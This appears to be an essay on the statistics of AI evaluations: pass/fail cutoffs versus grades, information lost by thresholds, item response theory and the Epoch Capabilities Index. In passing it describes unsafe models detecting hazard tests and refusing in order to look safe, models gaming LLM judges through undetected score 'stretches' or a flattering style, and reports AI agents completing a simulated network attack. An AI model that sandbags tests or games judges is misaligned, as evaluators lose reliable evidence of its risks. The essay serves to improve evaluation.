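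The first condition fails for a reader who wants a model in the middle of the range. For example, a firm may want a coding agent that is capable enough to fix its software but not so capable that it needs expensive security. The firm should accept only scores between two limits. A pass can still mean "use this model", but it has to depend on both limits instead of a single cutoff.

Refusals can break the second condition. Suppose 2% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones score exactly zero on a hazard test, because some unsafe models detect the test and refuse to take part. If one model in five is unsafe, a model that scores zero has a 56% probability of being unsafe, so the reader at L = 1 should withhold it while releasing models with slightly worse scores. The obvious fix is to report refusals as a separate grade instead of as very low hazard.

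### Comparing tests for this kind of decision

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that requiring one test to beat another for all decision problems is too strict a basis for comparison. He proposed comparing tests only on *monotone* decisions, in which a higher state calls for a higher action, and only when both tests have monotone likelihood ratios.

Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, describe the resulting order in terms of garbling. Unlike Blackwell's order, this one also allows noise that differs between states, as long as it is at least as likely to push results upwards in lower states as in higher ones. Such noise can only weaken the connection between high hazard and bad results.

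Lehmann's condition ranks a test that fails 0%, 50% and 100% of low-, medium- and high-risk models above a nearly useless one that fails 49%, 50% and 52%. Changing some of the first test's results reproduces the second test's fail rates: 49% of passes become fails for low-risk models and 48% for medium-risk models, while 48% of fails become passes for medium- and high-risk models. Making these changes requires already knowing each model's risk level, but they meet Lehmann's condition, so the first test is at least as good for every monotone decision.

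The same is true of tests G and H, where G was better than H for any two of the three states but not for all three together. Cheng and Kim credit Ian Jewitt with showing that we can check Lehmann's order by making Blackwell comparisons on pairs of states. So if the states are ordered by how often models fail, G is better than H for every decision that calls for more caution at higher risk. Liu's counterexample matters only for decisions without that structure, such as the firm's search for a model in the middle of the range.

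Lehmann's order doesn't rank every pair of tests that Blackwell's leaves unranked. With only two states, the two orders are the same for tests with monotone likelihood ratios, so the safety tests X and Y remain unranked. Definitions of a "monotone" decision also differ when there are three or more actions. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) gives an example with three actions where the middle one is the worst in every state. Economists' usual condition, *single crossing*, allows this, but Lehmann's original condition does not. In *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, Quah and Strulovici extended Lehmann's result to a class that includes decisions that meet either condition.

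Quah and Strulovici also considered decisions made on behalf of many people, such as those of a fund manager whose investors have different attitudes to risk. They showed that if the manager gets a more accurate signal, in Lehmann's sense, some new investment rule leaves every investor at least as well off. By the same reasoning, a regulator who adopts a more accurate test can find a release rule that is at least as good for someone with L = 1 and for someone with L = 10, because both want the model released if it is safe and withheld if it is not. The regulator can't do the same by moving the cutoff on the old test, since this reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

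### What the evaluator has to know about the reader

An evaluator who issues a verdict makes part of the reader's decision. Readers lose nothing by this if the evaluator knows what they stand to gain and lose, and if their stakes are similar. In the three-grade example, a lenient verdict suits readers with L = 1, and a strict one suits readers with L = 4 or L = 10. Reporting the three grades suits all of these readers, which no single verdict does. Stakes don't need to be identical for a single verdict to work, since every reader with L between 0.67 and 2.67 would follow the lenient one.

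A measure tied to one cutoff can miss differences that matter to readers who use another. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after practising with a classifier that was 94% accurate. One group saw the classifier's original, rather cautious probabilities, another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and the third saw only its yes/no answers. When researchers counted any estimate above 50% as "cancerous", accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in each group, with no clear difference between them. But only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling by about a third. That group's judgments might be more useful to a clinic that orders another test whenever the probability exceeds 10%, although a reader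 who acts at 50% has no clear reason to prefer them.

The evaluator also needs the base rate, meaning the share of unsafe models among those that come up for a decision. In the example, the reader should release when

P(grade | unsafe) / P(grade | safe) × odds that a model is unsafe × L < 1

The odds and L appear only as a product, so a reader with L = 1 and even odds should make the same decisions as one with L = 4 and odds of one to four. If half of all models were unsafe, the lenient verdict would no longer do as well as the grades at L = 1, because it would yield 0.25 and the grades 0.30. Quah and Strulovici use the same equivalence to show that fixing the base rate doesn't make tests easier to rank if the ranking must hold for all single-crossing payoffs. When the share of unsafe models changes between generations, a cutoff chosen for one generation can be wrong for the next, even if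 the test works equally well and readers' values stay the same.

Past decisions are a poor guide to the base rate. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) imagines a prosecutor who knows that a court convicts 40% of defendants and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. The share of defendants who are guilty could be as low as 20% or as high as 70%, depending on how earlier prosecutors presented their evidence. The prosecutor wants convictions, whereas an evaluator presumably wants good decisions, but inferring the base rate from past decisions is equally hard for both. A record of how often developers released models after an evaluation would be consistent with a similarly wide range of base rates.

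### When restricted access is possible

Developers often have a third option, such as releasing a model only to vetted users. Suppose restricted access is worth 0.5 if the model is safe and −0.5 if it is unsafe. At L = 4, the reader should release after a low grade, restrict after a mid grade and withhold after a high grade. The grades then yield 0.53. The strict verdict yielded as much as the grades when the only options were releasing and withholding, but it now yields 0.51, because the reader has to restrict every model that fails, including those with high grades. The lenient verdict still yields only 0.40.

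The loss of 0.02 is small here because restricting a dangerous model has little downside. The evaluator must know the full list of options before choosing how many messages to send. If a developer invents a safer form of access after the evaluation, the published verdict may not show which models that access suits.

With three ordered actions, the results still divide into consecutive bands under the conditions above. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, gives a test of whether someone's decisions could have come from such a rule. The test uses records of how often reviewers chose each action at each true hazard level. Bhatt proves that the choices are consistent with single-crossing payoffs and monotone evidence exactly when more cautious actions become relatively more common as the hazard rises. If reviewers restricted the safest models and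 released the medium-risk ones, for instance, no sensible set of cutoffs would explain their choices. The test is hard to apply in practice because the true hazard level of an unreleased model usually stays unknown.

### Adding a second run

At L = 1, the reader lost nothing by seeing the lenient verdict instead of the grade. Now suppose the evaluator runs the test again, and the two results are independent given whether the model is safe. Two grades yield 0.704, and two verdicts yield 0.664.

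The difference comes from models that pass once and fail once. A low grade and a high grade leave an 18% chance that the model is unsafe, so the reader should release it, while a mid grade and a high grade leave a 69% chance, so the reader should withhold it. Both combinations appear as one pass and one fail, with an average probability of 40%, so a reader who sees only these results releases all the models. The distinction between low and mid didn't affect the decision after one run, but it does when the other run receives a high grade.

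So a verdict that is perfect for one decision can be a bad record to keep for later ones. The best verdict for one run is also not always the best for two. The strict verdict was worthless at L = 1 after a single run, but two strict verdicts yield 0.690, more than two lenient ones. An evaluator who expects a second test should consider this when choosing the first cutoff.

Merging the results also changes how much a second run appears to be worth. With grades, the first run raises the expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.64 and the second adds 0.064. With lenient verdicts, the second run adds only 0.024. Borgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer call two sources complements if having either one makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. For this one decision, the grades behave like complements and the lenient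 verdicts like substitutes. A developer who has seen only verdicts could therefore conclude that repeating the test would waste money.

Evaluators sometimes reduce several runs to the best or worst one, which is another way of discarding detail. For the hazard test, the payoffs are:

| What the reader receives | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Higher-hazard grade of two | 0.616 | 0.520 | 0.372 |
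| Lower-hazard grade of two | 0.690 | 0.576 | 0.348 |
| Two lenient verdicts | 0.664 | 0.520 | 0.328 |
| Two grades | 0.704 | 0.576 | 0.476 |

At L = 1, the seemingly careful choice of reporting the worse of two runs leaves the reader worse off than a single run would, because too many safe models get a high grade through bad luck in one of their two attempts. At L = 10, reporting the more favourable run is worse than reporting a single one, because too many unsafe models get lucky. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026), which studies such summaries using Lehmann's order, similarly describes the comparison as typically "local", depending on the trade-off between the two types of error.

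An incident report, a red-team exercise or another organisation's test could have the same effect as a second run, and the evaluator can't know in advance what such evidence will contain. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) showed that one source is more valuable than another, whatever the reader's preferences and whatever else they may learn, exactly when each of its results either reveals the state or determines the other source's result. Grades meet this requirement because anyone who knows the grade can work out the verdict. Brooks and colleagues also found that Lehmann's order leads to the same requirement when the comparison has to hold whatever other evidence is available. Knowing that every future decision will be monotone is therefore not a sufficient reason to discard the grades.

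### One severe failure or a failure rate

Some decisions depend only on whether a model can do something at all. Suppose a laboratory would restrict any model able to give usable help with a chemical weapon. A model without that ability cannot produce a verified success, so one verified success settles the decision. The laboratory doesn't need to know the base rate or how often the model succeeds.

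Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) use this example in *The Illusion of Evaluation* to argue that a report should start from the decision it is meant to support. They work at Microsoft and present the paper as a practitioners' account, not an empirical study. In their view, a single verified, severe failure can justify fixing the fault, restricting the capability or delaying release, even if nobody knows how common the failure is. A claim about how common it is needs more, including a defined population of uses, a way of sampling from it, a denominator, a model of how often users will encounter the fault, and a way to account for failures that occur together.

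Suppose a support agent saves a firm $1 per conversation but sometimes issues a wrong refund that costs $50. The firm breaks even at a failure rate of 2%. Knowing that the agent has failed once barely helps the firm decide whether to use it, because nearly any agent will fail eventually. Three failures in 300 sampled conversations give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, so even with the count the firm can't be confident that the agent will save money. If the testers deliberately picked difficult customers, the 1% isn't an estimate of the failure rate the firm will see in use.

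The word "verified" is important in the chemical-weapon case. Suppose a grader wrongly reports a success in 1% of attempts by a model that can't do the task. Over 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of reporting at least one success. A rule that fails a model after a single reported success would then fail almost every model, and more testing would make this worse. Palia and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents. A message that a refund has gone through doesn't prove that it has, so the evaluator has to check the account. Checking the few reported successes in the same way can make a nearly useless verdict conclusive.

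Failing to find a success is much weaker evidence than finding one. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will get through 300 attempts without a success 74% of the time. If an attacker can try thousands of times, finding no successes in testing is not a reason to treat the model as incapable. The number of attempts also doesn't fully measure how thorough the search was, because, as Palia and colleagues point out, the failure rate in an adversarial test depends on the attacker's knowledge, strategy and budget. To use a pass, the reader has to know how hard the testers tried.

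This also makes such verdicts unsuitable for choosing between two products. Suppose products A and B each fail once in 1,000 attempts on average, and testers attack A 3,000 times and B 100 times. They will find at least one failure in A 95% of the time and in B less than 10% of the time. About 86% of the time, the report will read "A failed, B passed", although the two products fail at the same rate.

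## How much information does a cutoff discard?

The three-grade hazard test showed that a pass/fail verdict can serve one release decision as well as the full grade. But an estimate of how well a model performs always loses some precision when the evaluator turns continuous scores into passes and fails. How much it loses depends mainly on where the cutoff is.

### Turning scores into verdicts

Suppose a grader scores each of a model's responses on a continuous scale, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The evaluator knows σ and wants to estimate μ. *Fisher information* measures how sharply the probabilities of the results change when μ changes. In a large sample, the variance of the best estimate is 1 divided by the total information, so if each result provides half as much information, the evaluator needs twice as many results for the same precision.

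Each score provides information of 1/σ². Now suppose the evaluator records only whether the score reached a cutoff. Let c be the distance from the mean to the cutoff in standard deviations, Φ(c) the share of a standard normal distribution below c, and φ(c) the height of its bell curve at c. The response passes with probability p = 1 − Φ(c), and p rises at a rate of φ(c)/σ as μ rises. A pass/fail result provides information equal to the square of that rate divided by p(1 − p). Dividing this by 1/σ² gives the share of the information that the verdict keeps:

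share kept = φ(c)² / [Φ(c) × (1 − Φ(c))]

| Distance from mean to cutoff | Share kept | Verdicts needed to match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 763 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

With the cutoff at the mean, the share of information kept is exactly 2/π, or about 64%. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the same figure for a continuous measurement reduced to one bit. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) warn medical researchers that splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data.

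A cutoff discards more information the further it is from the mean score, because most of the verdicts are then the same. If 98% of responses pass, the evaluator can't tell an excellent response from one that barely passed, and has only a few failures to learn from. If a cutoff starts at the mean and models improve until the mean is two standard deviations above it, the share of information kept drops from 64% to 13%.

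*Optimal Grouping Criteria*, a University of Waterloo chapter on factory inspection, gives sample sizes for a related task. An inspector has to tell a process with the right mean from one whose mean is half a standard deviation higher, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of each kind of error. This takes about 236 parts if each is marked pass or fail with the cutoff halfway between the two means, 186 if they are sorted into three groups, and about 153 if they are measured exactly.

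A pass/fail verdict is enough for items that are simply right or wrong. For other items, if the cutoff is near the mean score and a verdict costs less than 64% as much as a score, the evaluator gets more precision for the same money by collecting verdicts.

The formula also works for a verdict on the whole model, with c as the distance from the model's expected total to the pass mark, measured in standard errors of that total. A longer test makes c larger because the standard error shrinks relative to that distance. For a model with a true success rate of 70% and a pass mark of 80%, the verdict keeps about 10% of the information in the total on a 100-item test, and well under 1% on a 300-item test. The longer test makes it more certain that the model is below 80%, but a reader who sees only "fail" still can't tell whether its success rate is 70% or 60%.

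### Models close to the pass mark

A pass/fail verdict keeps the most information when the model is close to the pass mark, but it is also least reliable there. Suppose a test has 100 independent items and a model needs 80 correct answers to pass. A model with a true success rate of 78% passes about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 82% passes about 75% of the time. If the evaluator tests the 78% model twice, with fresh items each time, the two verdicts will disagree 46% of the time.

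A buyer choosing between these two models by comparing their verdicts, and tossing a coin if the verdicts match, would pick the better model 69% of the time, compared with 76% using the scores. The test is too short to separate the models well either way, but the scores at least make it obvious that the models are close. Altman and Royston make the same complaint about medical cutoffs, which make very similar people just either side of a line look very different.

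Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, study this problem in manufacturing. Customers often approve a supplier if an index of how reliably its parts stay within tolerance is at least 1.33, and they typically estimate the index from 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang prove that the probability of approving a supplier exactly at the threshold tends to 50% as the sample grows, so more data can't make that decision predictable. More data does narrow the range of suppliers whose approval is uncertain, but only in proportion to 1/√n, so a model evaluator would need four times as many test items to halve the equivalent range. With a pass mark of 80%, it would take about 1,200 items to give both a model with a true accuracy of 78% and one with a true accuracy of 82% the right verdict 95% of the time.

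Jiang and Yang also found many cases near the threshold in data on 880 manufactured dimensions, and suggest that companies may run processes near it to balance quality against yield. AI developers could have a similar incentive. A developer who improves a model's safeguards only until they pass will tend to end up with a model near the cutoff.

An evaluator can reduce the number of wrong passes by raising the pass mark. A model with a true rate of 80% scores 87 or more out of 100 less than 5% of the time, so passing at a mark of 87 would be fairly good evidence of a true rate above 80%. But models with true rates near 87% would then pass only about half the time. Moving the pass mark changes which models get unreliable verdicts. If a score is reported as "81, give or take 8", readers can see that a pass/fail verdict on that model would be unreliable.

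The evaluator should choose the cutoff before seeing the results. Altman and Royston warn against trying several cutoffs and keeping the one that gives the most convincing difference, because this exaggerates the difference and makes it look more certain than it is.

### How many grades to keep

Cox (1957) asked how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal distribution. As Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, explains, Cox's criterion amounts to minimising the variance within the groups. For a normal distribution, this also keeps the most Fisher information about the mean, because the share kept is equal to the share of the variance that lies between groups. *Optimal Grouping Criteria* gives the best cutoffs and the resulting shares:

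| Number of grades | Best cutoffs, in standard deviations from the mean | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | −0.61, 0.61 | 81% |
| 4 | −0.98, 0, 0.98 | 88% |
| 5 | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38, 1.24 | 92% |

Adding a third grade recovers almost half of the information that a pass/fail result loses. Further grades help less, and seven keep 96% of the information. With five well-chosen grades, ten responses provide more information about the mean than nine exact scores. Altman and Royston say that the loss with four or five groups can be quite small, though they prefer to keep the original measurements. In one of their examples, a model of liver disease explained 31% more of the variability when it used patients' actual bilirubin levels than when it split them at the median.

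The shares in the table are maximums, and an evaluator will usually get less. The best three-grade scale puts 46% of responses in the middle grade, but a "partly correct" grade may be much rarer. If 17% of responses fall in a middle grade just below a cutoff at the mean, the three grades keep 72% of the information. Grades also keep less information as models improve. If the mean rises by two standard deviations, the best three-grade scale keeps 31% instead of 81%, which is still more than twice what the pass/fail verdict keeps.

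Grades matter more for measuring how much a model's performance varies. With a cutoff at the mean, half the responses pass whether the scores are tightly clustered or widely spread, so the verdicts give no information about the spread. If the reader already knows the mean, the best single cutoff keeps 30% of the information about the standard deviation, and the best pair of cutoffs keeps 65%. A reader who knows neither the mean nor the standard deviation cannot estimate them separately from one cutoff, however many responses the evaluator collects.

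### Changes that verdicts cannot show

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) examines pass/fail verdicts from language models that act as judges. Developers sometimes train a model by having a judge mark each response against several criteria and rewarding the model for every pass. Cole treats each verdict as a comparison between a hidden score and a cutoff. If training moves every score proportionally further from the cutoff or closer to it, which Cole calls a *stretch*, no score crosses the cutoff and every verdict stays the same.

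Suppose the hidden scores on one criterion have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is at 0. Then 84% of responses pass. Multiplying every score by 1.5 raises the mean and standard deviation to 1.5. The pass rate stays at 84%, but each failing score is now 1.5 times as far below the cutoff. If the judge has a second cutoff at −1, which separates "partly met" from "not met", the share of responses marked "not met" rises from 2.3% to 4.8%.

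Cole proves that if the hidden scores on all the criteria are jointly normal, pass/fail verdicts can never reveal a stretch, even with a full record of which criteria each response passed. Adding a second fixed cutoff to a criterion, which gives it three grades, is enough to rule out any stretch of that criterion. If the judge marks six criteria with three grades and the seventh as pass/fail, the seventh can still stretch undetected.

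Cole tested how visible a stretch would be in practice by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on maths problems from MATH and college science problems from SciBench. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged the responses on seven criteria with three grades each. Cole fitted the normal model to 8,192 early responses from each subject, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, which gave 14 cases.

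The pass/fail results didn't change in any of the 14 cases, as the proof requires. The distribution of three-grade results changed in every case, by a total variation distance of between 0.02 and 0.11. A change of that size is hard to detect from one response but easier to detect from many. With 1,024 responses and a 5% false-alarm rate, a statistical test on the grades detected the stretch at least 96.5% of the time in every case. The middle grade was enough to reveal the stretch even though only about one response in six received it.

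The 96.5% is an upper limit, because the test used the exact probabilities of every combination of grades before and after the stretch, which someone monitoring a real training run would have to estimate. Cole also made the stretches artificially, and four searches through responses from real training runs found no natural change that left the verdicts exactly as ordinary improvement would. The experiment therefore shows that a stretch can go undetected in the verdicts, but not that training tends to produce one.

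The normal model may also be wrong. Cole assumes that ordinary improvement comes from one underlying quality that affects all the criteria. On MATH and SciBench, predictions based on this assumption matched the changes during training better than assuming no change, although the errors were well above sampling noise. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, they were worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that health tasks are so varied that a model may improve on some criteria and not others. The proof about stretches doesn't depend on the assumption of a single underlying quality, but any attempt to separate real improvement from manipulation on such tasks would.

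Scales with more grades keep more information about the mean when the judge's cutoffs stay fixed. But on both MATH and SciBench the cutoffs drifted by more than sampling noise could explain, and each extra grade adds another cutoff that can drift. This is a reason to be cautious about long scales.

Even a judge's exact scores cannot distinguish a real improvement from a confident, flattering style that raises the score on every criterion by the same amount. Cole constructed two versions of the maths model with identical probabilities for all 2,187 combinations of grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. An evaluator needs other evidence, such as an answer key or an independent judge, to tell them apart.

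### All-or-nothing marks for a long task

Evaluators often count a long task as a success only if the agent finishes it, which puts the cutoff at the last step. Time horizons, which estimate the length of task a model can complete, use the same rule. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published both kinds of result for "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and those for GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, both from spring 2026.

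| Model | Full completions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Six older models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 16 or fewer |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 16 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | shown only on a chart |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | shown only on a chart |

Counting only full completions would show no change between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, but counting the steps completed shows progress. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average, while The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes the curves for older models such as GPT-4o as flattening out early. Step counts would have given a government much more warning of the first full completion.

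The average number of steps also discards the variation between runs. The three successful runs of the first Mythos Preview account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unsuccessful runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. An average of 22 could also have come from ten runs that all stopped at step 22, and that model would have posed a different risk. A list of the step at which each run stopped would distinguish these cases with only ten numbers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a measure in between, scoring each run by how many of nine milestones it reached.

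To see when the completions are enough, suppose an agent has the same chance p of succeeding at each step, independently of the others, and its run ends at the first failure. It then completes the whole 32-step attack with probability p^32.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed | Chance of 0 completions in 10 runs | Share of information about p kept by the completion verdict |
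|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 71% | 42% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 12% | 80% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 0.06% | 97% |

The last column compares the Fisher information in the completion verdict with that in the full record of steps. For an agent that succeeds at 98% of steps, the verdict loses almost no information, because the rare failures are spread almost evenly over the attack and their positions add little information about p. If the agent succeeds at only 80% of steps, nearly every run ends in the same verdict, so the verdict loses almost all the information in the step record.

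Real steps aren't equally hard, and agents can retry them or get stuck. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every step with the same probability, its average of 16 steps would imply a completion rate of about 22%, and it would have had only a 9% chance of failing all ten runs. The ten failures could be bad luck, but a few unusually hard steps seem a likelier explanation. If so, the step records are more useful than the table suggests, because they show where the obstacles are.

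If a model completes the task in none of ten runs, we can rule out a completion rate above 26% with 95% confidence. In the equal-steps model, this excludes a success rate of 98% per step but not 95%. Ten runs are far too few to exclude a completion rate of 3%, which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Small numbers of completions are also weak evidence of a difference between models. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and the first version three times, but if two versions were equally good and had nine completions in total, a gap at least this large would occur 37% of the time. AISI had other evidence that the later version was stronger, including its results on a second range, described below.

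The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. A model that fails within this limit might succeed with a higher one. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even six completions out of ten don't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

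Finally, a fail result doesn't show which ability the model lacked. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and the first version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

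## When can one score stand for many capabilities?

Adding up marks is safe if every item measures the same ability, even when some items are much harder than others. Evaluators can work out which total to take using *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and describes how the chance of a right answer depends on both. For AI, the test-takers are models, and the items can be single questions or whole benchmarks.

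### Plain totals, weighted totals and guessing

The simplest version is the Rasch model. If an AI model has ability θ and item i has difficulty b_i, the chance of a right answer is

P_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b_i)))

This is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Suppose also that, for a given ability, the answers are independent. Let x_i be 1 if the answer to item i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let t be the number of right answers. Multiplying the probabilities for all the items gives

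P(x | θ) = [e^(θt) / product of (1 + e^(θ − b_i))] × e^(−sum of b_i x_i)

The part in square brackets depends on the results only through t. The last part depends on which items the model got right, but not on its ability. The number of right answers is therefore a sufficient statistic for ability, by the factorisation criterion.

Suppose an easy item has difficulty −1 and a hard one has difficulty 2. A weak model with ability 0 gets them right 73% and 12% of the time, and a strong model with ability 2 gets them right 95% and 50% of the time. When either model gets exactly one of the two right, it is the easy one about 20 times in 21. So if readers know that the total is 1, they learn nothing more about the model's ability from which item it solved. Solving the hard item earns no extra credit because a model that did so with a total of 1 also missed the easy item, and the two results offset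 each other.

Items can also differ in *discrimination*, meaning how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Giving each item its own slope a_i changes the formula to

P_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

θ now multiplies the sum of a_i x_i, instead of t, in the probability of the whole record. The sufficient summary is therefore this weighted total, in which each right answer counts in proportion to its item's slope.

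Suppose a test has ten steep items (slope 2) and ten shallow items (slope 0.5), all of difficulty 0. One model gets 7 steep and 5 shallow items right, and another gets 5 steep and 7 shallow. Both have 12 right answers, but their totals weighted by slope are 16.5 and 13.5. Based on the best estimates of their abilities, the first model has a 69% chance of solving another steep item and the second has a 55% chance. On a long test with this mix of items, the plain count keeps about 74% of the Fisher information about an ability near 0.

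Real test questions do differ this much. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examines how 66 models did on 567 MMLU questions. Results on one question correlated at 0.84 with results on the rest of the test, but for some others the correlation was close to zero or negative. A question with a negative slope would get a negative weight, so a right answer would lower the estimated ability. It makes more sense to check such a question for mistakes.

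Guessing causes a different problem. If a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it with probability c, the formula becomes

P_i = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

If the easy and hard items above have four options each, c is 0.25. When a model gets exactly one of the two right, the correct answer is to the hard item 11% of the time for the weak model and 6% of the time for the strong one. Getting only the hard item right is now evidence that a model is weak, because a strong model would seldom miss the easy item and a weak model can get the hard one right by guessing.

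A right answer now deserves a weight of

a_i × e^z / (c + e^z), where z = a_i(θ − b_i)

For the hard item, this is 0.35 at the weak model's ability and 0.80 at the strong model's. The right weights depend on the ability the evaluator is trying to estimate, so no fixed set of weights gives a sufficient total. A reader generally needs to know which items the model got right, although a count is enough within any group of items with the same slope, difficulty and guessing rate.

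All three versions assume that performance on every item depends on a single ability. If programming skill and medication knowledge can vary separately, even a perfectly weighted total summarises the wrong quantity.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes it, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the original method. Anson Ho and his co-authors treated each benchmark as one large item. They assumed that model m's score on benchmark b would be

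score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 published scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

The available scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. If one model scores 60% on an easy benchmark and another scores 40% on a hard one, the linking models' scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. This is useful for tracking progress over many years, because no benchmark is informative for both GPT-2 and GPT-5.

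The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that gives each model a range of plausible values. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Methodology* also compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models in this range, but models far above the range will all score close to 100%, and models far below it close to 0%.

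The index values are relative to the other models and benchmarks in the data. A model's score can change when Epoch adds new results, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges, even if nobody has retested that model. The model could therefore cross a fixed pass/fail cutoff without any new evidence about it.

Ho and his co-authors acknowledged that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and wrote that they chose it for simplicity. This index fits fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors had a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A software firm that chose between these two families by their index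 alone would overlook a known difference in coding performance.

### Does one ability explain the scores?

If one ability drives every benchmark, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two came from different categories, such as maths and coding. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports a lower average correlation, about 0.45 to 0.50, between people's results on different cognitive tests.

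*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain such correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied it to a small set of well-known models and compared the result with Ilić and Gignac's larger factor analysis:

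| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor broke up once developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The last row is very weak evidence for this, as Krakauer partly concedes. With only four models and four benchmarks, unrelated random scores would give a first component that explains roughly 60% of the variance on average. The 90% figure probably overstates the general factor, because its 19 models range from Llama 2 to o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. Later models tend to be better at everything, which raises every correlation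 whether or not the benchmarks test the same ability.

The first component explains less of the variance, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a broader set of benchmarks. The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it filled in missing scores from similar models. The second component was only borderline significant. High scores on it corresponded to being good at agent tasks and bad at vision and advanced maths, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

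The post offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark data, but they lead to different predictions about a capability nobody has tested, such as answering medication questions in Welsh. A high index is a reason to expect a good result if there is one underlying ability, but if the abilities are separate, the result depends on whether the developer worked on anything similar. The post treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation.

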